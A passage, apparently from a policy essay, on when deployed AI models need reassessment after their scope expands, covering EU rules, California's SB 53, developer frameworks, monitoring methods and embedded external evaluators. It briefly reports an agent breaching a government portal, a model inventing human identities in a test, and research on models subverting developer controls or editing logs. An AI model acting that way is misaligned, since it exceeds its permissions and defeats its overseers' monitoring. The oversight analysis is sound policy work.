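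Supporters of full elicitation could reply that a model that fails the test need not be banned. A model that passed with the margin intact could be sold for use with any scaffold, and its weights could perhaps be released. If a model failed, its provider could still apply for a narrower scope that specified the filters, users, scaffold and token budget and kept the weights on the provider's servers. This seems the best use of the two methods, because it applies detailed limits only to models that need them. Providers of the most capable models would also bear the heaviest burden, since they would have to show that they could detect and stop a change of scaffold, budget or weights.

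## Rules on when a model must be reassessed

A provider that can detect a change of scaffold, budget or weights still has to decide whether the change calls for a new assessment. Existing rules use four kinds of trigger: the model's scope (how people use it and what it can act on), its capability in tests, the compute used to train it, and the time since its last assessment.

A change can meet one kind of trigger for reassessment without meeting the others. If an insurer lets a model pay claims that it previously only summarised, the model's scope widens, but its test scores, training compute and age stay the same. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games rose steeply in a better scaffold, with no extra training and no new use.

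Rules based on compute or time are the easiest to check. A company plans a large training run in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use, and counting months requires no tests. But neither measure shows what a deployer has connected to the model. Changes in scope or capability are more closely tied to what can go wrong, though someone has to judge when a change is large enough to matter.

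### What providers report to the EU

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk throughout a model's life. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

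The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties, and the Commission and the AI Board have judged it adequate for that purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, European Commission, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter in full.

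A signatory must prepare a Model Report before it places a model on the market. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Three of the required parts would together make up much of a scope statement:

- Measure 7.1 covers how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it. It also covers the versions on sale, what the model can act on, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions.
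- Measure 7.2 covers why the provider considers the systemic risks acceptable, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- Measure 7.3 covers, among other things, the provider's assumptions and uncertainties about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems.

For example, a provider might conclude that its model cannot carry out long cyberattacks. It would list software engineering as an expected use under Measure 7.1, and it might record an assumption under Measure 7.3 that deployers run one copy at a time. It might add under Measure 7.2 that its conclusion would no longer hold if anyone could use more than 50 million tokens on a task.

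The Code also covers some of what surrounds a model. Signatories accept that they should consider foreseeable system designs, connected software and inference compute. They must also test the model with scaffolding and tools that match those they expect deployers to use. A provider that sells a coding agent therefore cannot rely only on tests of short chat answers.

### How close Measure 7.2 comes to an operating limitation

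An aircraft's maximum speed marks the limit within which engineers have shown it is safe to fly, and a condition under Measure 7.2 can mark a similar limit for a model. If such a condition occurs, the Code lists that as a reason to update the Model Report. In the cyberattack example, the 50-million-token condition would be well bounded, and the provider could observe it on its own servers.

The most important difference is who sets the limits. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's limitations, while an AI provider writes its own conditions under Measure 7.2 and decides whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the provider's report but does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after sales begin, if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim version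 without delay.

The Code also does not require the conditions to be measurable. "No more than 50 million tokens for each task" would satisfy Measure 7.2, but "a substantial improvement in agent scaffolding" might too, and it lets the provider decide later what counts as substantial. A provider that wanted to avoid updates would have a reason to choose the vaguer wording. The AI Office could object, but the Code has no standard wording for it to insist on.

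Another weakness is that the conditions do not bind the people who use the model. A pilot must obey the limitations in the flight manual, which is kept in the cockpit, but a deployer may never see a Measure 7.2 condition because the full Model Report goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Code does not specifically require that summary to include the conditions. A company could therefore build a product that invalidates the provider's safety argument without knowing about that argument.

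The conditions also concern only systemic risk. If a hospital's discharge letters became less accurate after a change of scaffold, that would probably not affect the justification. Measure 7.2 therefore resembles a limit on the most dangerous things a model might do, and leaves the quality of ordinary work to other rules.

These gaps would be fairly easy to narrow. The AI Office could ask providers to state each condition as a number where possible, and to tell deployers about the conditions that deployers control. Making the conditions as binding as an aircraft's limits would be harder, because someone would have to approve them and someone would have to stop deployers from exceeding them.

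### When the report needs updating

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. The Code's examples of such grounds include material changes in:

- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies or affordances, for instance through further training, access to additional tools or more inference compute
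- how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems.

Serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods can also be grounds for reassessment. So Measure 7.6 covers both scope and capability, and it would apply to many changes that leave a model's weights unchanged.

The deadline depends on who made the change. A provider that deliberately changes a model must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed version for sale. The Code treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model, so a provider that added a web browser to its assistant would probably have to do both before launch. If a deployer connects the model to a browser, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update.

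That difference is sensible, since a provider cannot assess a change before it hears of it. But the deployer's version may be just as risky, and people may already be using it. The provider also decides which changes are material. A provider with a wide safety margin could reasonably argue that adding a browser does not undermine its justification, while one with almost no margin would have to reassess the model after the same change. Measure 7.6 therefore requires reassessment after a change in scope only when the change materially affects the provider's own argument about systemic risk.

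Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip this in three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report; a more capable model will take its place among their most capable within a month; or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been fully assessed. For the last exemption, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

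The six-month rule does not cover a model that has fallen behind its provider's newer ones. Companies may keep using such a model for years, with better scaffolds and more tools than it had at release. The provider would still have to respond to a material change, but it would not have to check for one on a fixed schedule.

Between full assessments, signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. That list includes most of the dimensions of an operating scope. A provider could, for example, repeat its automated hacking tests whenever it doubled the token limit or opened the model to a new group of users. It would have to describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages systemic risks.

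### One model throughout its life

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) determine whether a changed model counts as new. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities and includes anything the provider later does to develop that model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers often merge models, compress them or train one on another's outputs, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

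A provider therefore cannot escape its duties towards an old model by giving an updated version a new name, and its risk assessment must continue throughout the model's lifecycle. But a provider could give a model new skills, a larger budget and new tools without legally creating a new model, so the assessment made before the model first went on sale would not automatically be repeated. Recertification would then depend largely on Measure 7.6, or on whatever equivalent a company outside the Code had adopted.

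One procedure in the guidelines resembles a conditional approval. A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is far less capable than the leading models. The Commission strongly advises the provider to include other relevant information, such as the tools it expects the model to use. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties for models with systemic risk end. The provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially.

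Suppose the Commission accepted such an argument partly because a model would have no access to a command line. If the provider later added that access, this could be a substantial change in the facts, and the Commission could withdraw the exemption. An official decision would then depend on a stated condition of use, much as a drug's approval depends on its indication. However, the procedure only exempts models from the stricter rules, and a model that remains subject to them receives no comparable decision.

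### The one-third rule

When another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The guidelines give a formula for estimating how much compute a given amount of training uses, which works for some large language models that use all their parameters on every token:

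C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the trained numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

Suppose a law firm tunes a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters on 10 million (10⁷) tokens of its own contracts, about as much text as 75 novels. The tuning takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is about 1.7 million times higher. The firm would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach it. One of the language models in the Commission's examples used 18 trillion tokens for its whole training.

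Many deployers will not know how much compute the original training took. If they cannot estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The law firm would still use less than 1/500,000 of the higher figure. Oddly, for this model, a company that knew the original compute could use three times as much compute as one that did not.

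The Commission intends the rule to apply rarely. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider, so that developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because tuning a larger model on the same data takes more operations, so a fixed limit would treat models of different sizes unequally.

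The one-third compute threshold is a reasonable measure of paperwork but a poor measure of changed risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can undermine a model's safeguards, and the tuning that taught Toolformer to use tools would have needed over 300 times as much compute to reach that threshold. A regulator could still rely on the underlying test of whether a change significantly affects a model's systemic risk, because removing safeguards might do so at any amount of compute. But the numerical threshold gives companies little reason to expect a regulator to do this.

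The best defence of the rule is that the original provider remains partly responsible for smaller modifications. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it would change the risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code supports this reading, since it requires safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and tests that use fine-tuning to reveal what a model can do. This defence works best when the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. The guidelines mention control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who has modified the model, so tuning through a provider's interface might count as the provider's own change.

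A company that crossed the threshold would not automatically need approval either. It would mainly have to document its own changes and training data for an ordinary general-purpose model, but for a model with systemic risk it would take on the full duties and have to notify the Commission.

The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk has become dated too. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold stays fixed while training compute grows, the AI Office will have to divide its attention among many models that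 are no longer near the frontier.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act comes closer to recertification for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. After a "substantial modification", such a system needs a new conformity assessment, which is a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a provider began selling its applicant-ranking tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, the new purpose could require a new assessment even if the software stayed the same.

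This trigger follows scope more directly than anything in the Code, but it does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Systems already in service by then will fall under the rules only if their designs change significantly. An old system put to a new use without a design change might therefore stay outside the rules, although under Article 25 a change of purpose can shift duties to the company that makes the change.

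Under draft guidance from May 2026, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them. The system would then count as high-risk, as Mayer Brown explains. A company that sells an assistant "for any task" would have to either meet the stricter requirements for high-risk systems or write down what the assistant is not for. Written exclusions would give regulators at least a rough scope statement.

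### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes the developer's later fine-tuning. The model in the worked example, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall under the EU's stricter rules but not California's.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so the law does not provide a period for objections beforehand.

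SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. One company could choose an increase in test scores, while another could choose a new training run or access to new tools. This flexibility may suit a fast-moving technology, because a company's engineers know which changes matter. But it also lets a company choose criteria that its modifications will rarely meet.

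The phrase refers to a version of the model. A developer could read it to include a version with powerful new tools, but it hardly covers a customer putting the existing version to a new use. SB 53 thus requires developers to publish something like an indication, but does not require new evidence when the model is used beyond it. It does require large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company, which would cover some changes of scope before public release.

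New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to follow California's SB 53 more closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. A company can use one document to address much of what these laws and the EU Code require. METR's example framework for the EU Code, for instance, also draws on SB 53.

Applied to four possible changes, the main rules give different results:

| Change | EU Code, Measure 7.6 | EU one-third rule | SB 53 |
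|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a web browser | Reassessment before release, if the change undermines the safety justification | No effect | New report only if the developer counts the change as substantial |
| A deployer connects the model to its bank account | Update after the provider learns of it, if systemic risk is affected | No effect | No new report |
| A deployer tunes the weights on ten million tokens | Update after the provider learns of it, if systemic risk is affected | Far below the threshold | Probably no new report |
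| Six months pass | Update for the most capable models, with exceptions | No effect | No new report on the model |

Only the Code has a trigger that could apply in every row. The bank account would rarely meet it, because one firm's payments are unlikely to pose a systemic risk. Even if the firm lost all its money, the provider might have no grounds to update its Model Report.

### Company frameworks

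Leading developers adopted reassessment triggers before the law required any. Early triggers relied heavily on effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the same year set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 aimed for a sixfold one. Over a 64-fold increase, these rules would have called for about six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

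Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used time-based triggers to account for improvements that need little compute. Both originally planned to retest after three months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic extended this to six months in the October 2024 version of its policy. A fixed interval makes some allowance for better scaffolds, but it stays the same whether a month brings no progress or a much better scaffold.

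Later versions rely more on judgement about capability and deployment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers each new frontier model that the company plans to release, and agents that substantially advance what its AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company. It also covers a significant change in deployment conditions that means the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. This second condition is close to the idea of an expansion, since the weights may stay the same. However, it covers changes that OpenAI makes, not a deployer's decision to give the model more authority.

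Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Because these criteria are based on capability, a version with the same abilities but access to far more sensitive systems might not require a new assessment, even though a mistake could do more damage.

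Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced the fourfold interval with risk reports every three to six months, so time became its main trigger. One of its thresholds, for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, also depends on how people use the model. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing.

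A model could cross the threshold without any further training if its developer came to rely on it more and gave it more access. For example, it might begin by suggesting code to Anthropic's engineers and, a year later, run their experiments and manage the computers on which they train new models. This shows that a company can define a danger threshold partly by scope. The threshold would be hard to apply precisely, though, because "highly relied on" has no obvious unit. A company might measure reliance by the share of code changes the model makes without human review, or by how long the company's work could continue if the model were switched off.

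### What is binding

The AI Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers must show that they comply with the Act by other means, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignored the one-third rule would be taking a risk.

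Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to punish breaches. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

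The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, but the provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release or expand one. The Commission would have to find a problem with the model before it could act, whereas the FDA must approve a new indication before a company can market a drug for it.

Company frameworks began as voluntary promises, and SB 53 has made part of them enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its framework requires new tests before it releases a model's weights, skipping those tests could break state law. The developer could still lawfully weaken that requirement by changing its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

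## Whether an expansion can be detected

Most rules on reassessment take effect only when somebody notices a change. Under the EU Code, for example, a provider need not respond to a deployer's change until it learns of the change. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company can hardly hide a drug trial, since hospitals and funders take part. But a deployer can give an agent much more authority by changing one setting, and people outside the company may not find out.

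### Who can see what

How much anyone can observe depends on how the model reaches its users. A provider may sell its own product, such as a chat app, or offer a programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. A third-party cloud company may also run the model for its own customers. Some models have weights that anyone can download. Developers also use their own models internally, sometimes months before customers do. The table shows who can normally observe each dimension of a scope.

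| | Provider's own product | Programming interface | Third-party cloud | Downloadable weights | Use inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Provider | Deployer; provider sees requests | Deployer; cloud company may see requests | Deployer only | Developer |
| Users | Provider sees accounts | Deployer; provider sees the deployer's account | Deployer; cloud company sees the deployer's account | Deployer only | Developer |
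| Tools | Provider | Deployer; provider sees requests to use them | Deployer; cloud company may see requests to use them | Deployer only | Developer, if teams keep records |
| Autonomy | Provider sees approvals | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer only | Developer, if teams keep records |
| Scaffold and budget | Provider | Deployer; provider counts tokens | Deployer; cloud company counts tokens | Deployer; a hosting company may see computing use | Developer |
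| Tuning | Provider | Provider | Cloud company; provider if told | Whoever tunes the model | Developer |

Regulators are missing from the table because they see only what one of these companies records and passes on.

Even in its own product, a provider sees accounts and clicks, which don't reliably show how many people are using it or how attentive they are. The shared subscriptions in the distillation dispute show how far the number of accounts can differ from the number of people. The provider sees even less when a deployer uses its model through a programming interface. It might receive a request to use a tool called "send payment", but it cannot tell whether an employee confirmed the payment first. A deployer can also build a scaffold that sends planning to one company's model and coding to another's, so that neither provider sees the whole job.

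A very popular scaffold is easier to notice. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, let developers run Claude as an always-on agent through ordinary subscriptions. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic blocked such platforms from using subscriptions in April 2026 and charged them by usage instead, arguing that they strained its infrastructure. One firm running a single such agent would have added almost nothing to that strain.

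The entries in the third-party cloud column depend on contracts. A cloud company may promise its customers not to share their prompts with the model's developer, who then learns little more than how much the model was used. With downloadable weights, a hosting company might notice heavy use of computing power without knowing its purpose.

An expansion inside a developer may be hard to detect even though the company owns all the logs. Dozens of teams may hold them, and nobody may be responsible for putting them together. It may have taken OpenAI almost eight weeks to find its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal in its own records.

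### Means of detection and what they miss

Providers can analyse conversations in bulk without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only the groups above a minimum size. In a test, Clio recovered the known topics of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. That is good enough to show whether people use a model more for programming than for cooking. It is much less useful for detecting a forbidden use that makes up one conversation in 10,000, because the errors could easily outnumber the real cases. If only a few people are responsible, analysts also won't see their conversations as a group, because it will fall below the minimum size.

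Rare events cause the same difficulty in Anthropic's study of agents' autonomy, where Claude classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. If Claude had misclassified 0.5% of the reversible calls, about 60% of the calls it classified as irreversible would actually have been reversible.

Account and tool-call logs involve less guesswork. A log can show which account requested which tool, when, and whether anyone approved the call. Logs are most informative for tools that do one thing. An entry for a refund tool shows a refund, whereas an entry for a command line may show only that the agent ran a program it had just written. Logs also need protection from the agent, because a log the agent can edit is only as reliable as the agent.

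An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests that shows which system is acting and for whom. It helps recipients such as website owners, who otherwise see only anonymous traffic. If OpenAI's agent had carried one, the Australian government might have traced the breach itself instead of waiting for OpenAI to report it. A digital signature can make an identifier hard to forge, but an agent can still omit it. A website that wanted to exclude unlabelled agents would have to tell them apart from people, and Mythos 5 invented human identities during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

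A register of deployments would list each system in use, its deployer and its purpose. Utah's published agreements do this for the prescribing pilots, and the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. A register depends on deployers knowing they have something to declare, and the staffing agency that began ranking applicants might not know this. An entry can also become outdated without anyone lying. A regulator could compare the register with providers' logs, for example by asking why a system registered for drafting letters makes thousands of payment requests.

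Incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong and someone has recognised it. If accountants use the coding agent from the invented scope statement and their programs happen to work, there is no incident to report. The number of reports is also hard to interpret. It may rise because more people use the system or because a company has become more honest.

A provider or regulator can repeat the same evaluations on a deployed system every month, which can reveal unannounced changes such as a swapped model, a stronger scaffold or a missing filter. Because the testers supply their own prompts, they would not learn from these evaluations that nurses have started using an office assistant. Tests also become less informative as models improve. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, and it turned to a survey of 16 staff,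 according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for risks that arise while the developer is already using the model internally. Such a test also cannot show whether the developer's monitors cover all its deployments.

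### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Suppose that a provider runs a classifier, a program that sorts sessions into those inside and outside the approved scope. One session in 10,000 is out of scope. The classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which would be an impressive performance for a boundary as vague as "legal advice". These invented figures give the following results for a million sessions:

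| | At first | After out-of-scope use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions out of scope | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 99 | 198 |
| Wrong flags | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 3.8% |

A flag on its own is therefore weak evidence against a user. If the provider suspended every flagged account, at first about 98% of the suspensions would be mistakes. The provider could still try to track the total number of flags over time without accusing anyone.

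If p is the share of sessions that are out of scope, the share that the classifier flags is:

q = 0.99p + 0.005(1 − p)

When p doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, q rises only from about 0.510% to 0.520%. To be confident that such a rise is not chance, a statistician might ask for a difference of three standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the random variation in an estimate. With n sessions in each period, this requires:

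n ≈ 9 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

The result is about 9.5 million sessions in each period. A provider with ten million sessions a day would collect enough in one day before the change and one day after it. A deployer with 1,000 sessions a day would need 26 years for each period. The real requirement would probably be higher, because the formula treats sessions as independent, but one persistent user can produce hundreds of similar ones.

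A large provider may thus see a trend that none of its deployers could see alone. But the calculation assumes that the classifier wrongly flags exactly 0.5% of permitted sessions in both periods. If that rate fell to 0.49%, there would be about 100 fewer wrong flags per million sessions, nearly canceling the 99 extra correct ones, and the total would barely change even though out-of-scope use had doubled. If the rate rose to 0.51%, there would be about 100 more wrong flags, which would look like a doubling even if out-of-scope use had not changed. Either shift could easily happen when the provider updates the classifier, or when more students ask innocent questions about viruses during exam season.

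Rerunning the classifier on a fixed set of old sessions would catch the first problem but not the second, because the old sessions contain no new kinds of question. Human review would handle both problems better. Reviewers could check a random sample of flags to estimate the share that is correct. That share doubles from 1.9% to 3.8% with the expansion and hardly changes when the false-flag rate drifts a little. By the same three-standard-error rule, about 1,440 checked flags per period would be enough, which a provider would collect from about 280,000 sessions. The small deployer would still need about nine months for each period, and both the provider and the deployer would need reviewers who can judge the scope reliably.

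### Slow expansion

Sudden changes are easier to detect than gradual ones. Suppose an agent's average number of actions between human reviews grows by 5% a month, and the deployer's software raises an alert if the average rises by more than 10% from one month to the next. After two years, the agent would be taking more than three times as many actions between reviews, and the software would never have raised an alert. If the software instead compared each month's average with the average at approval, it would raise an alert in the second month.

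The longest turns in Claude Code also grew gradually, and Anthropic could see this because it had kept comparable figures from the start.

Expansion in kind is harder to measure than expansion in quantity. A company might connect an assistant to its calendar in January, its email in March, its contracts folder in June and its electronic signature service in September. Each request looks like a small addition to a system that has caused no trouble. By September the assistant can negotiate and sign a contract, which nobody would have approved in January. To detect this, a reviewer would need to compare the whole set of permissions with the scope statement at each new request, instead of judging the request alone.

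Aviation researchers have a more exact way to tell how close a system is to its boundary. Christensen and colleagues build an operational design domain from recorded conditions. They give any new condition x a closeness score, αᵢ(x), for each recorded condition. The score is 1 when x matches the recorded condition and falls towards 0 as x moves away. They then combine the scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

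A condition x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Held-out records and a stated allowance for wrongly excluding acceptable conditions determine that threshold. Because the score falls gradually, an operator could watch it approach the threshold and act before the aircraft left the domain.

This method works for quantities such as altitude and speed. Engineers could similarly score requests to a language model by how closely they resemble the requests in its tests, but resemblance is a poor guide to risk. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller for an adult differs by only a word or two from the same question about a toddler. The method suits tokens, unattended hours and payment sizes much better than it suits what the model is used for.

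### The privacy cost

Reviewers would read about 1,400 permitted conversations in each period to check 1,440 flags. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and may stop if they expect a stranger to read the conversation. Hospitals and law firms may have a legal duty to keep such material from the provider.

A provider can detect some expansions without reading conversations. Tool names, token counts and approval times reveal a good deal about tools, autonomy and budget. They reveal much less about use, and checking limits on users requires the provider to know more about people's identities. A scope statement that relied mainly on limits on tools, autonomy and budget would therefore intrude less on privacy and be easier to monitor.

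Deployers could also run the classifier themselves and send the provider only the number of sessions and flags. Together they might cover 9.5 million sessions without sending the provider any conversations. The provider would need to place some trust in deployers, who would have a reason to report low numbers. False-flag rates would also differ between deployers such as a hospital and a games company. Very intrusive monitoring might also push the users with the most to hide towards downloaded weights, which the provider can't monitor.

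### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When a developer uses a model internally, the opposite problem arises, because the company may have ample records that outsiders never see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot that examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

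Anthropic went further in the autumn, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would let outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions.

The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what the researchers publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally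 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms are much better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

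METR carried out its first assessment from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, without payment. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

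The public saw little of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had described in October.

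Even so, the assessors could report something that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A scope regulator would want a finding much like this one, because it concerns whether a company had crossed its own threshold without acknowledging it.

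OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The programme that the company described in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It covers four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone would detect it.
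- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors' contact with staff is also more limited. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to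 deepen the relationships.

Rules on publication limit the assessors further. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like" and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights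 are valuable because they at least let readers learn what an assessor could not examine.

METR's team at Anthropic could probably tell if internal use had widened, because it can see internal data on AI usage and ask engineers what they now let the models do. It would have to repeat the same measurements over time, such as the share of code changes that no human reviews and the number of sensitive systems that agents can enter. These measurements would also make Anthropic's threshold for models that people rely on heavily somewhat more concrete. Fifteen interviews in eleven weeks can describe the situation in one autumn, but the team would need a second round with the same questions to detect a trend.

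At OpenAI, Apollo is the most likely to detect an expansion, because its task includes internal use. But it is looking for models that work against their developers, so it could miss a team letting a well-behaved agent run experiments overnight without review. That would expand the agent's authority without any subversion. The other three might notice such a change by accident, but their tasks do not require them to look for it.

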